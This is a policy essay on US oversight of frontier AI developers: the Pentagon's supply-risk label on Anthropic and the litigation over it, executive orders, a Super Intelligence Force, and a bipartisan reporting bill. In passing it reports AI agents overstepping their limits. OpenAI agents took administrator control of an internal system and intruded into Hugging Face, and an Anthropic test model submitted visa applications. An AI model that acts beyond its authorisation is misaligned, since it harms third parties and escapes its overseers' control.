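The Pentagon has a real interest in predictable suppliers, because a commander cannot plan a mission around a tool whose maker might object to it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. But the Pentagon could have dealt with it by buying from someone else, as Lin said it was free to do. At the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large model is a black box in this sense, including those the Pentagon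 bought instead. Anthropic differed in its contract terms, so if the supply-risk label stands, any supplier that openly limits how the military may use its software could face the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, while the injunction protects Anthropic from the wider boycott. A victory on rehearing may come too late to restore the business, because by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

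Constantin also reports that a presidential memorandum from June requires suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. This addresses the concern raised in Michael's memorandum for every supplier, without labelling any of them. It has a safety drawback, though, because a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a military model must now get permission before fixing it.

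### An accord, a task force and a bill

Outside the military, the administration has mostly asked for cooperation. The June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days' access instead of 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The National Security Agency is to decide which models count as frontier models, using a secret benchmark (heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*). Secrecy stops developers from tuning a model to fall just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

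On 29 September, with the break-in at Hugging Face still in the news, the White House announced another executive order and an accord on "super intelligence" that AI chief executives had signed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented them as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

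Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael. In mid-October they warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case was the Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules.

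The warning did not define an incident or specify how many hours count as delay, so a careful company cannot tell whether it has complied. Companies still have reason to take it seriously, because Ferguson's agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents in the same week, and Michael had already shown what could happen to a supplier that clashed with the Pentagon.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, is much more specific. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights, report past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without being asked, and certify every 90 days that the information is still accurate. They would also have to report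 a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that it was material.

The Hugging Face case is a rough test of those deadlines. On 5 July OpenAI found that its agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. If the company had recognised this as material that day, its report would have been due on 12 July, while agents were still inside Hugging Face. The Pentagon could then have asked why the tests had restarted. But the deadline starts only when a company recognises a problem, which rewards slow recognition, and OpenAI was slow to recognise this one. The report would also go to the Pentagon, and the bill does not appear to require the company to warn the victim.

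| Measure | Legal authority | Penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test reports, 2023 to January 2025 | Survey power in the Defense Production Act | Fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, if wilful |
| Supply-chain designation, March 2026 | Procurement laws of 2010 and 2018 | Exclusion from military systems |
| Early access to models, June 2026 | Executive order; participation is voluntary | None |
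| Executive order and accord, September 2026 | No statute reported | None reported |
| Demand to report incidents, October 2026 | No statute reported | None stated |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | A new statute, if Congress passes it | Probably loss of contracts, and damages for false certification |

The last entry depends on a general law, the False Claims Act, under which a contractor that knowingly gives the government a false certification to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. The false certification must matter to the payment, so the Pentagon would have to show that it actually treated the reports as a condition of the contract.

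### What the government's own purchases bring with them

The government can act quickly through its purchasing power. The Pentagon went from ultimatum to formal designation in a week, while the courts took about six months to give their main rulings. Using this power can also cost a company more than a fine would. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, whereas the fine under the Defense Production Act is less than a frontier AI company's operating costs for an hour.

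A government customer can also learn things about a model that ordinary regulators, such as consumer protection agencies, lack the access and clearance to learn. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, and intelligence agencies can judge a model's hacking ability against secret knowledge of real attacks. This may be the best reason to involve the security agencies in overseeing frontier AI, whatever one thinks of how they treated Anthropic.

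But the public sees little of this. Nobody outside the government could comment on the memorandum about Anthropic, and the company received it only after suing. The 2023 safety reports were confidential too. Policy therefore changes with little warning or explanation. In 2023 the White House used emergency law to collect information about dangerous models, in January 2025 it stopped asking for this information, and in October 2026 it demanded prompt reports without a statute to back the demand.

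The government's roles as overseer and customer also conflict. An overseer should want developers to be candid about what their models cannot do safely, but the Pentagon, as a customer, wanted fewer limits and treated a supplier's public warnings as evidence of hostility. Michael is now building the system through which developers will report breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, so companies will be reporting to an official who also helps decide whether the military buys from them. Some companies will tell him everything to keep his trust, and others will wait until they are sure the failure was serious. Congress could reduce the temptation to wait by sending the reports to an office that buys no AI and by barring the Pentagon from excluding a company for promptly reporting a failure.

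The EU's AI Act exempts AI that serves only the armed forces or national security, as Constantin points out, which has helped Europe avoid some of this conflict. A European developer that refused a military use would therefore rely on its contract alone, without facing designation under the Act or having a regulator to turn to.
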